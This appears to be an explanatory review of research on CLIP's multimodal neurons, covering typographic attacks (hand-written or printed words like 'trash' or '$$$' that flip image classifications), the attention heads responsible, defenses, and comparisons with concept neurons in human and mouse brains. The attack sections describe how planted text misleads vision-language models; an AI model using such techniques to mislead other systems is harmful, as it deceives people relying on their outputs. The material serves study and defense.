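For a larger test, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text in one font at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. A linear probe on the CLIP model RN50x4 classified the results. An attack succeeded if it changed the top answer to the intended class. Without added text, 74.2% of the classifications were correct.

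| Added text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found "shark" by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked as attacks. Because the word is part of the class name, that attack shows only that CLIP recognizes written words. The researchers found the other three texts by looking through the neurons, and none of these texts appears in the name of its class. A neuron for waste containers also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". OpenAI identifies the neuron behind the piggy bank attack as a finance neuron, number 1330, which responds to piggy banks and to "$$$".

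Looking at the neurons therefore helped the team find words that work, although a person might have guessed "trash" without doing so. The researchers selected attacks that seemed promising, so the success rates don't show how well a randomly chosen word would do.

### Adversarial patches and the Stroop effect

Earlier researchers had fooled classifiers with adversarial patches, stickers designed to make a network mistake the object they are on for something else, such as a toaster. Goh and colleagues consider the success rates of their typographic attacks competitive with those of adversarial patches, though the two experiments used different models.

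Typographic attacks work only on models that have learned to read, but they need no program and no access to the model's weights. Goh and colleagues point out that a six-year-old could carry one out. Carter and colleagues also fooled a model without optimization by pasting a baseball onto a whale, but that worked because the ball's stitching looked like a shark's mouth. The word "trash", by contrast, looks nothing like a waste container, so CLIP must have learned the connection between them.

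People also have trouble ignoring words. In the Stroop test, they name the color of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different color. When Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify such words by ink color, its error rate was very high. They suggest that CLIP, unlike people, cannot take longer over the harder cases.

The comparison is loose, because people in a Stroop test know to ignore the word. CLIP only compares a picture with a list of possible captions, and "green" is a plausible caption for the word "green" in blue ink. The same applies to the apple, since captions often repeat the words in a picture. CLIP's answer is a mistake only because the user wanted to know what the object was.

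### Separating reading from seeing

The attacks show that text in a picture can change CLIP's answer, but they don't show that neurons that respond to both words and objects are responsible. Separate neurons for words and objects could lead to the same mistake. Because the attacks change the picture, showing that the shared neurons cause the mistake would require changing those neurons while keeping the picture the same.

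Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, asked whether CLIP's ability to read can be separated from the rest of its vision. Using only the image encoder, they first compared each ImageNet photograph with 1,000 pictures of written class names. The closest picture showed the right name for 10.6% of the photographs, about a hundred times the rate expected by chance. The image encoder therefore produces somewhat similar embeddings for a written word and the thing it names, though matching photographs to class names with the text encoder is far more accurate.

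They then tested whether CLIP can read meaningless strings by making pictures of three to eight random letters and asking it to find the matching string among 20,000. It succeeded for about 62% of the nonsense strings, compared with 76% of real words. CLIP had probably never seen most of these strings, so it must read at least partly from the letters rather than from the word's meaning.

To separate the two abilities, Materzyńska and colleagues multiplied CLIP's image and text embeddings by a matrix W that reduces them from 512 numbers to fewer. One version of W was meant to keep what CLIP sees and discard what it reads. Its training pulled a photograph, the same photograph with a word written on it, and the name of the object closer together, while pushing the altered photograph away from the written word. The loss also included the penalty

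0.5 · ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Here I is the identity matrix. The penalty keeps W close to orthogonal, so W can rotate the embeddings and drop some directions but can't stretch the others much. This prevents the training from distorting CLIP's embeddings to suit the task. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 12.9%.

A made-up embedding of four numbers shows why dropping directions helps. Suppose the first two numbers measure how much something looks like an apple and an iPod, and the last two measure how strongly the written words "apple" and "iPod" appear. The text "apple" has the embedding (1, 0, 1, 0) and "iPod" has (0, 1, 0, 1). An apple with an "iPod" label has (3, 0, 0, 4), so it scores 3 for "apple" and 4 for "iPod". After W drops the last two numbers, it scores 3 and 0. In CLIP, no single number has such a clear meaning, so the program has to find the right combinations.

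Materzyńska and colleagues trained a second matrix to keep only the model's ability to read. The table compares the two versions with the original model. For the second row, the researchers wrote random words and nonsense strings on the photographs.

| Task | Original CLIP | Reading removed (256 numbers) | Only reading kept (64 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
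| Name the object when the photograph has text on it | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Read a real word | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Read a nonsense string | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

A small part of the embedding holds nearly everything CLIP needs for reading, and that part is almost useless for recognizing objects. But the first matrix is a poor defense, because it gains 7.6 points on photographs with text and loses 6.4 on those without.

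This result is compatible with neurons that respond to both a word and a thing, because a combination of neurons can separate what each neuron mixes, as with superposition. But it makes it less likely that shared neurons fully explain the attacks, since CLIP's final embedding still distinguishes the text in an image from the objects in it.

### Finding the heads that read

The matrix changes only CLIP's output, so it doesn't show where in the network the reading takes place. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts responsible for it in five CLIP models with vision transformers. Such a transformer processes image patches together with a "class token", a list of numbers that becomes the image's embedding after passing through the layers. Along the way, attention heads add information from the patches to the class token. For each picture, a head divides its attention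 between the patches and the class token itself, in shares that add up to 1.

Hufe and colleagues wrote wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written class. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The text probe's accuracy was poor through the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network to more than 99% at the end. Something in the later layers was evidently passing information about the text to the class token.

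To find out what, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on that text:

T = (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

If a head gives 40% of its attention to the class token, 48% to the patches with text and 12% to the other patches, its score is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8, even though the text covers only a small part of the picture. Most heads had no preference for text, but a few in the second half of the network had very high scores.

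A high score doesn't prove that a head causes mistakes, so the researchers changed the heads' attention directly. They set the share of attention on the class token to a chosen value α and scaled the shares on the patches to add up to 1 − α. With α at 0.9, the head in the example gives the text only 8% of its attention. The attacks became less effective as α rose and more effective as it fell. Because the pictures stayed the same, this is direct evidence that these heads help cause the failure.

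Hufe and colleagues' defense prevents selected attention heads from writing to the class token. Their program goes through the heads from the highest score down and switches off each one whose removal improves accuracy on attacked images, as long as accuracy on ordinary images falls by less than one percentage point in total. It switched off between 8 and 29 heads per model, at most about a tenth of the model's heads. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with misleading text, and by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs of real objects with misleading notes.

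One of these heads, in the sixth layer of the smallest model, attends more to the patches when a picture contains text. It did the same for a group of unaltered ImageNet photographs, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags.

These experiments identify attention heads, rather than neurons like the one for finance, as a route by which text reaches CLIP's output. Goh and colleagues had also studied a ResNet, which has no such heads in most of its layers. From its neurons, they correctly predicted that CLIP would fail and which words would make it fail. These studies did not test whether the attack on a ResNet would still work without those neurons.

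### Finding them without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labeled photographs to decide which attention heads to switch off. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) chose them without labels. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the later layers of five CLIP models, keeping each attention head's features separate. They then gave each feature a clarity score, which is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the images that activate it most.

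A feature for Siamese cats has a high clarity score because its images all look alike, while a feature for text has a low score because its images may include a bottle, a book cover and a street sign that share only lettering. The researchers switched off the heads whose features had unusually low average clarity scores. A second score, which measures how strongly the text in a picture supports each feature, picked out many of the same heads.

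Switching off the selected heads raised one model's accuracy from 39% to 86% on one set of photographs. To check that the choice of heads mattered, Liu and colleagues also switched off 20 random sets of the same size in each model. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5 and +8 points, depending on the model. Switching off the selected heads gave higher accuracy than the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest.

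In another control, the researchers replaced the words in their test pictures with scrambled letter shapes and again ranked the heads by how strongly they reacted. In the smallest model, the new ranking was almost identical to the old one (a correlation of 0.98). These heads therefore seem to detect the appearance of writing, whether or not it means anything, unlike a neuron that connects the word "spider" with the animal.

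### Comparing the defenses

Other defenses require some training, but they differ in which part of the model they change:

- Fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on pictures with misleading text. A method called PAINT then averages the new weights with the original ones, so that the model keeps more of its other abilities.
- Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns an artificial word, which it inserts before the class name in the text encoder's input.
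- Joseph and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. They compared its features on the same photographs with and without added text, and switched off 495 of 49,152 features that were associated with text.

Liu and colleagues compared several defenses on the same five models. The table gives the average accuracy at naming the object. The middle three columns cover public collections of images with misleading text, and the last covers images to which an image editor added text in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

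| Defense | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT photographs | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads with low clarity scores | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| The same heads, only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

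All the defenses help considerably, but none restores accuracy on every collection to the level for ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. The Dyslexify paper reported somewhat better results for Dyslexify, but these were still mostly below those of the new method. The new method loses one point of accuracy on average, but 3.3 points in the largest model. The last row shows a way to reduce this loss. The program first measures how active each selected head is on photographs without text, then switches it off only for images on which it is much more active than usual.

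Joseph and colleagues tested a different, smaller CLIP model, so their results don't fit into the table. Their defense raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on the PAINT photographs and from 54% to 79% on Materzyńska's, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same model. Their defense changes the image encoder and Defense-Prefix changes the text, so the researchers could combine the two, which raised accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs to 88%.

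A much simpler defense does better than Dyslexify. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran a standard text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. For all five models, accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs was 2 to 11 points higher than with Dyslexify, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires running an extra program on every image and reveals nothing about how CLIP works. Both points are fair, but someone who only wants a more reliable classifier might still prefer blurring. The experiments on attention heads are more valuable as evidence about the cause of the failure.

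None of these tests used attackers who knew about the defense and tried to get around it. Liu and colleagues expect that their method might miss heavily distorted, handwritten or very faint text.

### Newer models

Many current vision-language models answer questions about pictures by giving a language model the output of an image encoder, often a version of CLIP. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models resist misleading text. They photographed objects next to handwritten notes with unrelated words on them, for a total of 1,162 pictures with 660 kinds of objects and 206 words or phrases. They also made a copy of each picture in which a patch of the note's color covers the writing.

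Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so random guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 models that match images with text, as CLIP does, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows some of these models, followed by four that write answers.

| Model | Note covered | Misleading word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
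| OpenAI's CLIP, large vision transformer | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, a later model from Google | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's original CLIP models do much worse than guessing, so they usually choose the written word. Among CLIP-like models, size makes no noticeable difference, but training data does. The accuracy of models with the same design ranged from 68% to 92% depending on the training dataset. With one dataset, accuracy was 88.7% when the data was unfiltered and 71.2% after the dataset's makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the best matches between images and captions. This fits with what Lin and colleagues found, that OpenAI's CLIP favors images whose text repeats the caption. A model used to filter training data can evidently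 pass its weakness on to later models.

Both versions of LLaVA use the large OpenAI encoder in the second row, which does very badly by itself. The larger version is still right 85% of the time, so its language model must recover much of the information about the object. This may be because LLaVA's language model receives information from all the image patches, including those without text, while CLIP compresses everything into one embedding. But larger models don't always resist these attacks better. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion weights, scored 71%. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that resists text better did not clearly help in a preliminary experiment.

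GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so the table may overstate the problem for today's strongest models. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tried their defense, switching off text heads, on somewhat newer open models. It raised accuracy slightly on Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and had no significant effect on InternVL3.5. In Gemma, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. Findings about how CLIP processes written text therefore transfer only partly to models that pass every image patch to a language model.

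Fewer measurements exist for systems that act on camera images. Westerhoff and colleagues included phrases such as "no left turn" because of their importance for self-driving cars, and they cite earlier work on typographic attacks against driving models. But their own test asks a model to name an object in a photograph, which doesn't show whether a car would turn or brake at the wrong moment. Hufe and colleagues came closer to practical use by testing a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, adding misleading text reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% without reducing accuracy on the unaltered images.

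### The price of not reading

Disabling a model's ability to read appears to do almost no harm to its performance in these experiments because the researchers measured the effect mainly on collections such as ImageNet, where few photographs require reading. In other kinds of images, text is often the best evidence for what the picture shows. Materzyńska and colleagues note that the writing on products and signs often names the thing it is next to.

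Hufe and colleagues measured the loss of reading ability directly by asking CLIP to pick the right word for a picture of text from a short list. Dyslexify reduced accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% in their smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% in their largest. They recommend the altered models only where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading, as it might for images of skin lesions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method must also sacrifice some reading ability, but they left measuring the loss to future work. Switching heads off only when they are unusually active doesn't avoid this loss, because a useful street sign can activate them as much as a misleading note.

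Losing the ability to read text would matter more for a model that answers questions. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models read the text in images almost perfectly but are poor at recognizing its style. People use these models to ask about menus, forms and screenshots, so the models would be much less useful if a defense stopped them from reading text.

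Whether a model should use the text in an image depends on the question. For an apple labeled "iPod", the right answer is "apple" if the user asks what the object is and "iPod" if the user asks what is written on it. Some researchers therefore let the user decide. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that LLaVA 1.5 did better on attacked images when it was instructed not to let text affect the answer. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes such instructions itself. It can represent either the written word or the object, and instructing it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading labels.

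Newer tests of defenses also measure whether a model can still read text when it needs to. *QuISE* (2026) presents a defense that targets content irrelevant to the question, and its tests include 1,000 questions that a model can answer only by reading text in the image, so a defense that blurred all writing would fail them.

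## Comparisons with neurons in human and animal brains

Long before CLIP, neuroscientists had found human neurons that respond to one person in photographs, drawings and writing. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains for 7 to 10 days to find where the seizures started, and had chosen the locations on medical grounds alone. The researchers recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and helps to form long-term memories.

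### Neurons for Halle Berry and the Sydney Opera House

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had excited a neuron, and usually the written names as well. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

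An electrode often picks up several neurons at once, so a "unit" in these recordings is either a single neuron or a small group whose signals the researchers couldn't separate.

| Recorded units | Number |
|---|---|
| All units | 993 (343 single neurons and 650 groups) |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded consistently to different pictures of one subject | 51 |
| Responded to a person or thing and its written name, but to no other name | 8 |

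The 132 responsive units each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested which units responded to a subject rather than to a particular picture. They scored each unit by the chance that a random picture of the subject causes more spikes than a random other picture. Suppose two pictures of an actress cause 5 and 3 spikes, and three other pictures cause 0, 1 and 4. The actress picture causes more spikes in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A unit qualified only if its score was higher than the scores for 99 random groups of pictures. The median score of the 51 units that qualified was 0.94.

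The Halle Berry neuron fired for photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and her written name. It also fired when she was dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not for pictures of Catwoman that didn't show her. A group of neurons responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera". It also responded to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the opera house. That response matched the patient's belief, but a visual resemblance between the two buildings could also explain it.

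### How similar are CLIP's neurons?

Some of CLIP's neurons closely resemble those found in humans. Another of the patients' neurons responded to Jennifer Aniston. Goh and colleagues found no CLIP neuron specifically for her, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that fires for her. OpenAI was surprised that CLIP has neurons for emotions, animals and famous people, the same three kinds that researchers had recorded in epilepsy patients.

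Like CLIP's neurons, the human neurons can respond weakly to related subjects. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later paper by Quian Quiroga's group about a neuron that fired for Oprah Winfrey and, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The neuron also responded to Winfrey's name, written or spoken.

| | Human medial temporal lobe | CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
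| Forms of one subject | Photographs, drawings, written names and sometimes spoken names | Photographs, drawings and written names |
| Related subjects | The Oprah Winfrey neuron responds weakly to Whoopi Goldberg | The Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence |
| Source of the associations | Probably the patient's own experience | 400 million images with captions |
| Likely function | Memory | Matching images with captions |

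It is harder to compare how narrowly the neurons respond. The human recordings suggest sparse coding, in which only a few neurons respond to any one picture. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues think that each neuron may respond to several subjects. If each responded to only one of 10,000 people and things that a patient knows, a set of 94 pictures would include the right subject for about one neuron in a hundred. The researchers found responsive units more easily than that, though partly because they had selected pictures that produced responses.

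The researchers who studied CLIP had no such limit on the number of images and could also measure weak responses. If they had shown it 90 pictures and counted only strong responses, the Trump neuron might have seemed to respond only to Trump.

A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds only to one person, such as one's grandmother. Goh and colleagues think CLIP's neurons don't fit this description, because they also respond to subjects associated with the person. Researchers disagree about whether human neurons are grandmother cells, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain widely uses them.

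The clearest difference is that the human neurons are connected with memory. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures, so these neurons probably aren't necessary for recognizing what a picture shows. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think the neurons' responses develop as a person repeatedly encounters pictures and words related to the same subject. CLIP also learns from pictures and words that occur together, but its weights stay fixed after training, and its neurons are a step in computing the embedding. When Goh and colleagues quoted Quian Quiroga on the importance of the human neurons, they left out the part about memory because they considered it less relevant to CLIP.

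### Synthesizing images for living neurons

In 2005, researchers could discover what a human neuron responded to only by guessing which pictures to show. Activation maximization avoids this guessing, but it requires the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, which backpropagation cannot compute for a brain.

One solution is a search that doesn't need slopes. A generator network turns codes into images, a monkey looks at them, and a program uses the recorded neuron's firing rates to choose the next codes. Ponce and colleagues published experiments of this kind in 2019. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes the same kind of generator that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for artificial neurons in 2016. The generator again limits which images the search can find. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*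 (2026) is therefore useful because it reports two searches run side by side for the same neuron, each with a different generator.

The other solution is to train a network to predict a neuron's responses and then synthesize images for the network. Bashivan and colleagues did this in 2019 for neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. The images activated the living neurons, as Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) recount in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*.

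### From high-low frequency detectors to mouse neurons

In 2020, Olah and colleagues mentioned in "Zoom In" that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors might also exist in animals. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons with a similar preference in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. They found them with a four-step procedure:

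1. On the first day, awake mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, the researchers trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. On 100 photographs that they had kept out of training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after adjusting for noise. This figure covers 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.
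3. For each neuron under study, they synthesized the image with the highest predicted response, then 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible but still excited the neuron.
4. On the second day, they showed the synthesized images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

In the third step, the program looks for images x_1 to x_20 that are as far apart as possible in their pixel values, subject to the condition

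a(x_i) ≥ 0.85 · a(x*)

Here x* is the best single image and a is the predicted response. Like the diversity term for artificial neurons, this method reveals which features the neuron requires, because those features have to appear in all 20 images.

The researchers first tried the method on simulations of the two textbook types of V1 neuron. A simple cell responds to stripes at an exact position, while a complex cell still responds when the stripes shift. The synthesized images reproduced both behaviors.

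Many of the real neurons fit neither description. All 20 images showed the same pattern in one part of the receptive field, but different pieces of a larger texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this "bipartite invariance".

The predictions largely held in living neurons. On average, across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, less than the predicted 85%. The table compares other images with the varied ones.

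| Images shown to the mice | Response, relative to the varied images |
|---|---|
| The best image, altered in random directions | 55% |
| Photographs similar to the best image | 63% |
| A texture filling the whole receptive field | 31% |
| A fixed pattern in one part and pieces of texture in the other | 86% |

The first two kinds of images were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, so the neurons tolerate only particular changes. The last two rows support the division into two parts. Most of these tests used neurons whose images varied a lot, but a random selection of neurons gave similar results.

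The link with high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of 1,200 neurons. In about 77% of them, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. The researchers also gave their model over a million crops from photographs of birds with known outlines. In the crops with the highest predicted responses, the edge of the bird tended to line up with the border between the two parts of the receptive field. When they replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes, the model predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image with a boundary. For 39.2%, the two sides of the preferred image differed only in how fine the stripes were.

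In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings support this for the synthesized images, but the researchers tested the bird and stripe images only on the model, so those results are still predictions. In the bird photographs, the fineness of detail was only weakly related to the predicted response, with median correlations of 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part. A more direct test would be to show mice the patterns that researchers used for the fifteen detectors in InceptionV1, with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other.

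Ding and colleagues say the mouse neurons closely parallel these detectors, but InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine detail in general, while a mouse neuron prefers a particular texture. Replacing that texture with another neuron's reduced the response to 74%. The mouse neurons also need a specific pattern in the other part, and replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%.

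It is also unknown whether the mouse brain builds these neurons as InceptionV1 builds its detectors, by combining a high-frequency group with a low-frequency one. Ding and colleagues examined some of the wiring using MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a map of the connections between its neurons. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them signals. On a scale where 0 is an ideal simple cell and 1 an ideal complex cell, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs of neurons that ran close together but had no connection. The difference is small and comes from only 19 sending neurons.

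### Images for regions of the human brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in the human brain without surgery, but each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart modeled a voxel's response as a weighted sum of about 78,000 activations from the classifier Inception V3. They fitted the weights to recordings of people watching film clips, then synthesized images with the 2017 method of waves and random shifts.

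The images for regions known to respond to faces contained eyes and mouths, and those for regions that respond to scenes contained buildings and streets. Shinkle and Lescroart then synthesized images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, each person's response was highest for the images made for that region. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region for the other. Images based on data from four people also had this effect in some regions of four other people's brains.

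Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesized images for a larger model of the brain but did not test them on people. The model predicted that the best synthesized image for a face region would excite it about four times as much as a photograph of a face. For a region that responds to motion, the still images had streaks, like a long-exposure photograph. The images for a region that responds to places showed only lines, which Bladon and Bent did not interpret as scenes. They also replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had produced, so the figure somewhat overstates how reliably the method produces faces.

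### Shared solutions or shared tools

Part of the resemblance between brains and networks could come from using networks to model brains. In Shinkle and Lescroart's model, a synthesized image can contain only what Inception V3 can detect. Suppose a brain region responds to hands, but the network can detect hammers and not hands. Hands and hammers often appear together, so the fitted weights would favor the hammer detector, and the synthesized image would show a hammer. Researchers could discover the mistake by showing people that image, but not from the model's prediction alone.

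This objection applies less to the mouse study, because its networks learned from the neurons' responses rather than from ImageNet's labels. Ding and colleagues also obtained similar images with a different network design and a different method of synthesis. The mice saw ImageNet photographs only during the experiment, so they are unlikely to have acquired the feature from the same pictures as InceptionV1. A more plausible explanation is that objects often differ from their backgrounds in texture, which makes such differences useful to both mice and InceptionV1 for finding boundaries.

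CLIP's resemblance to the human brain is weaker evidence that the two arrived at the same solution. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and people who associate Pence with Trump tend to mention them together, so the model could have learned such associations without processing images as the brain does. Researchers also noticed the resemblance only after looking through many neurons, some of which were likely to match a famous example from the brain.

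The suggestion that animals might have high-low frequency detectors came years before the mouse study, whose method assumed nothing about fine and coarse detail. But the suggestion was vague, and it concerned only one of many features found in networks. Nobody has systematically counted how many of the others have counterparts in animals.

Ding and colleagues have become more cautious. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They left this out of the published abstract, and in the discussion they say only that the feature may be common to both.
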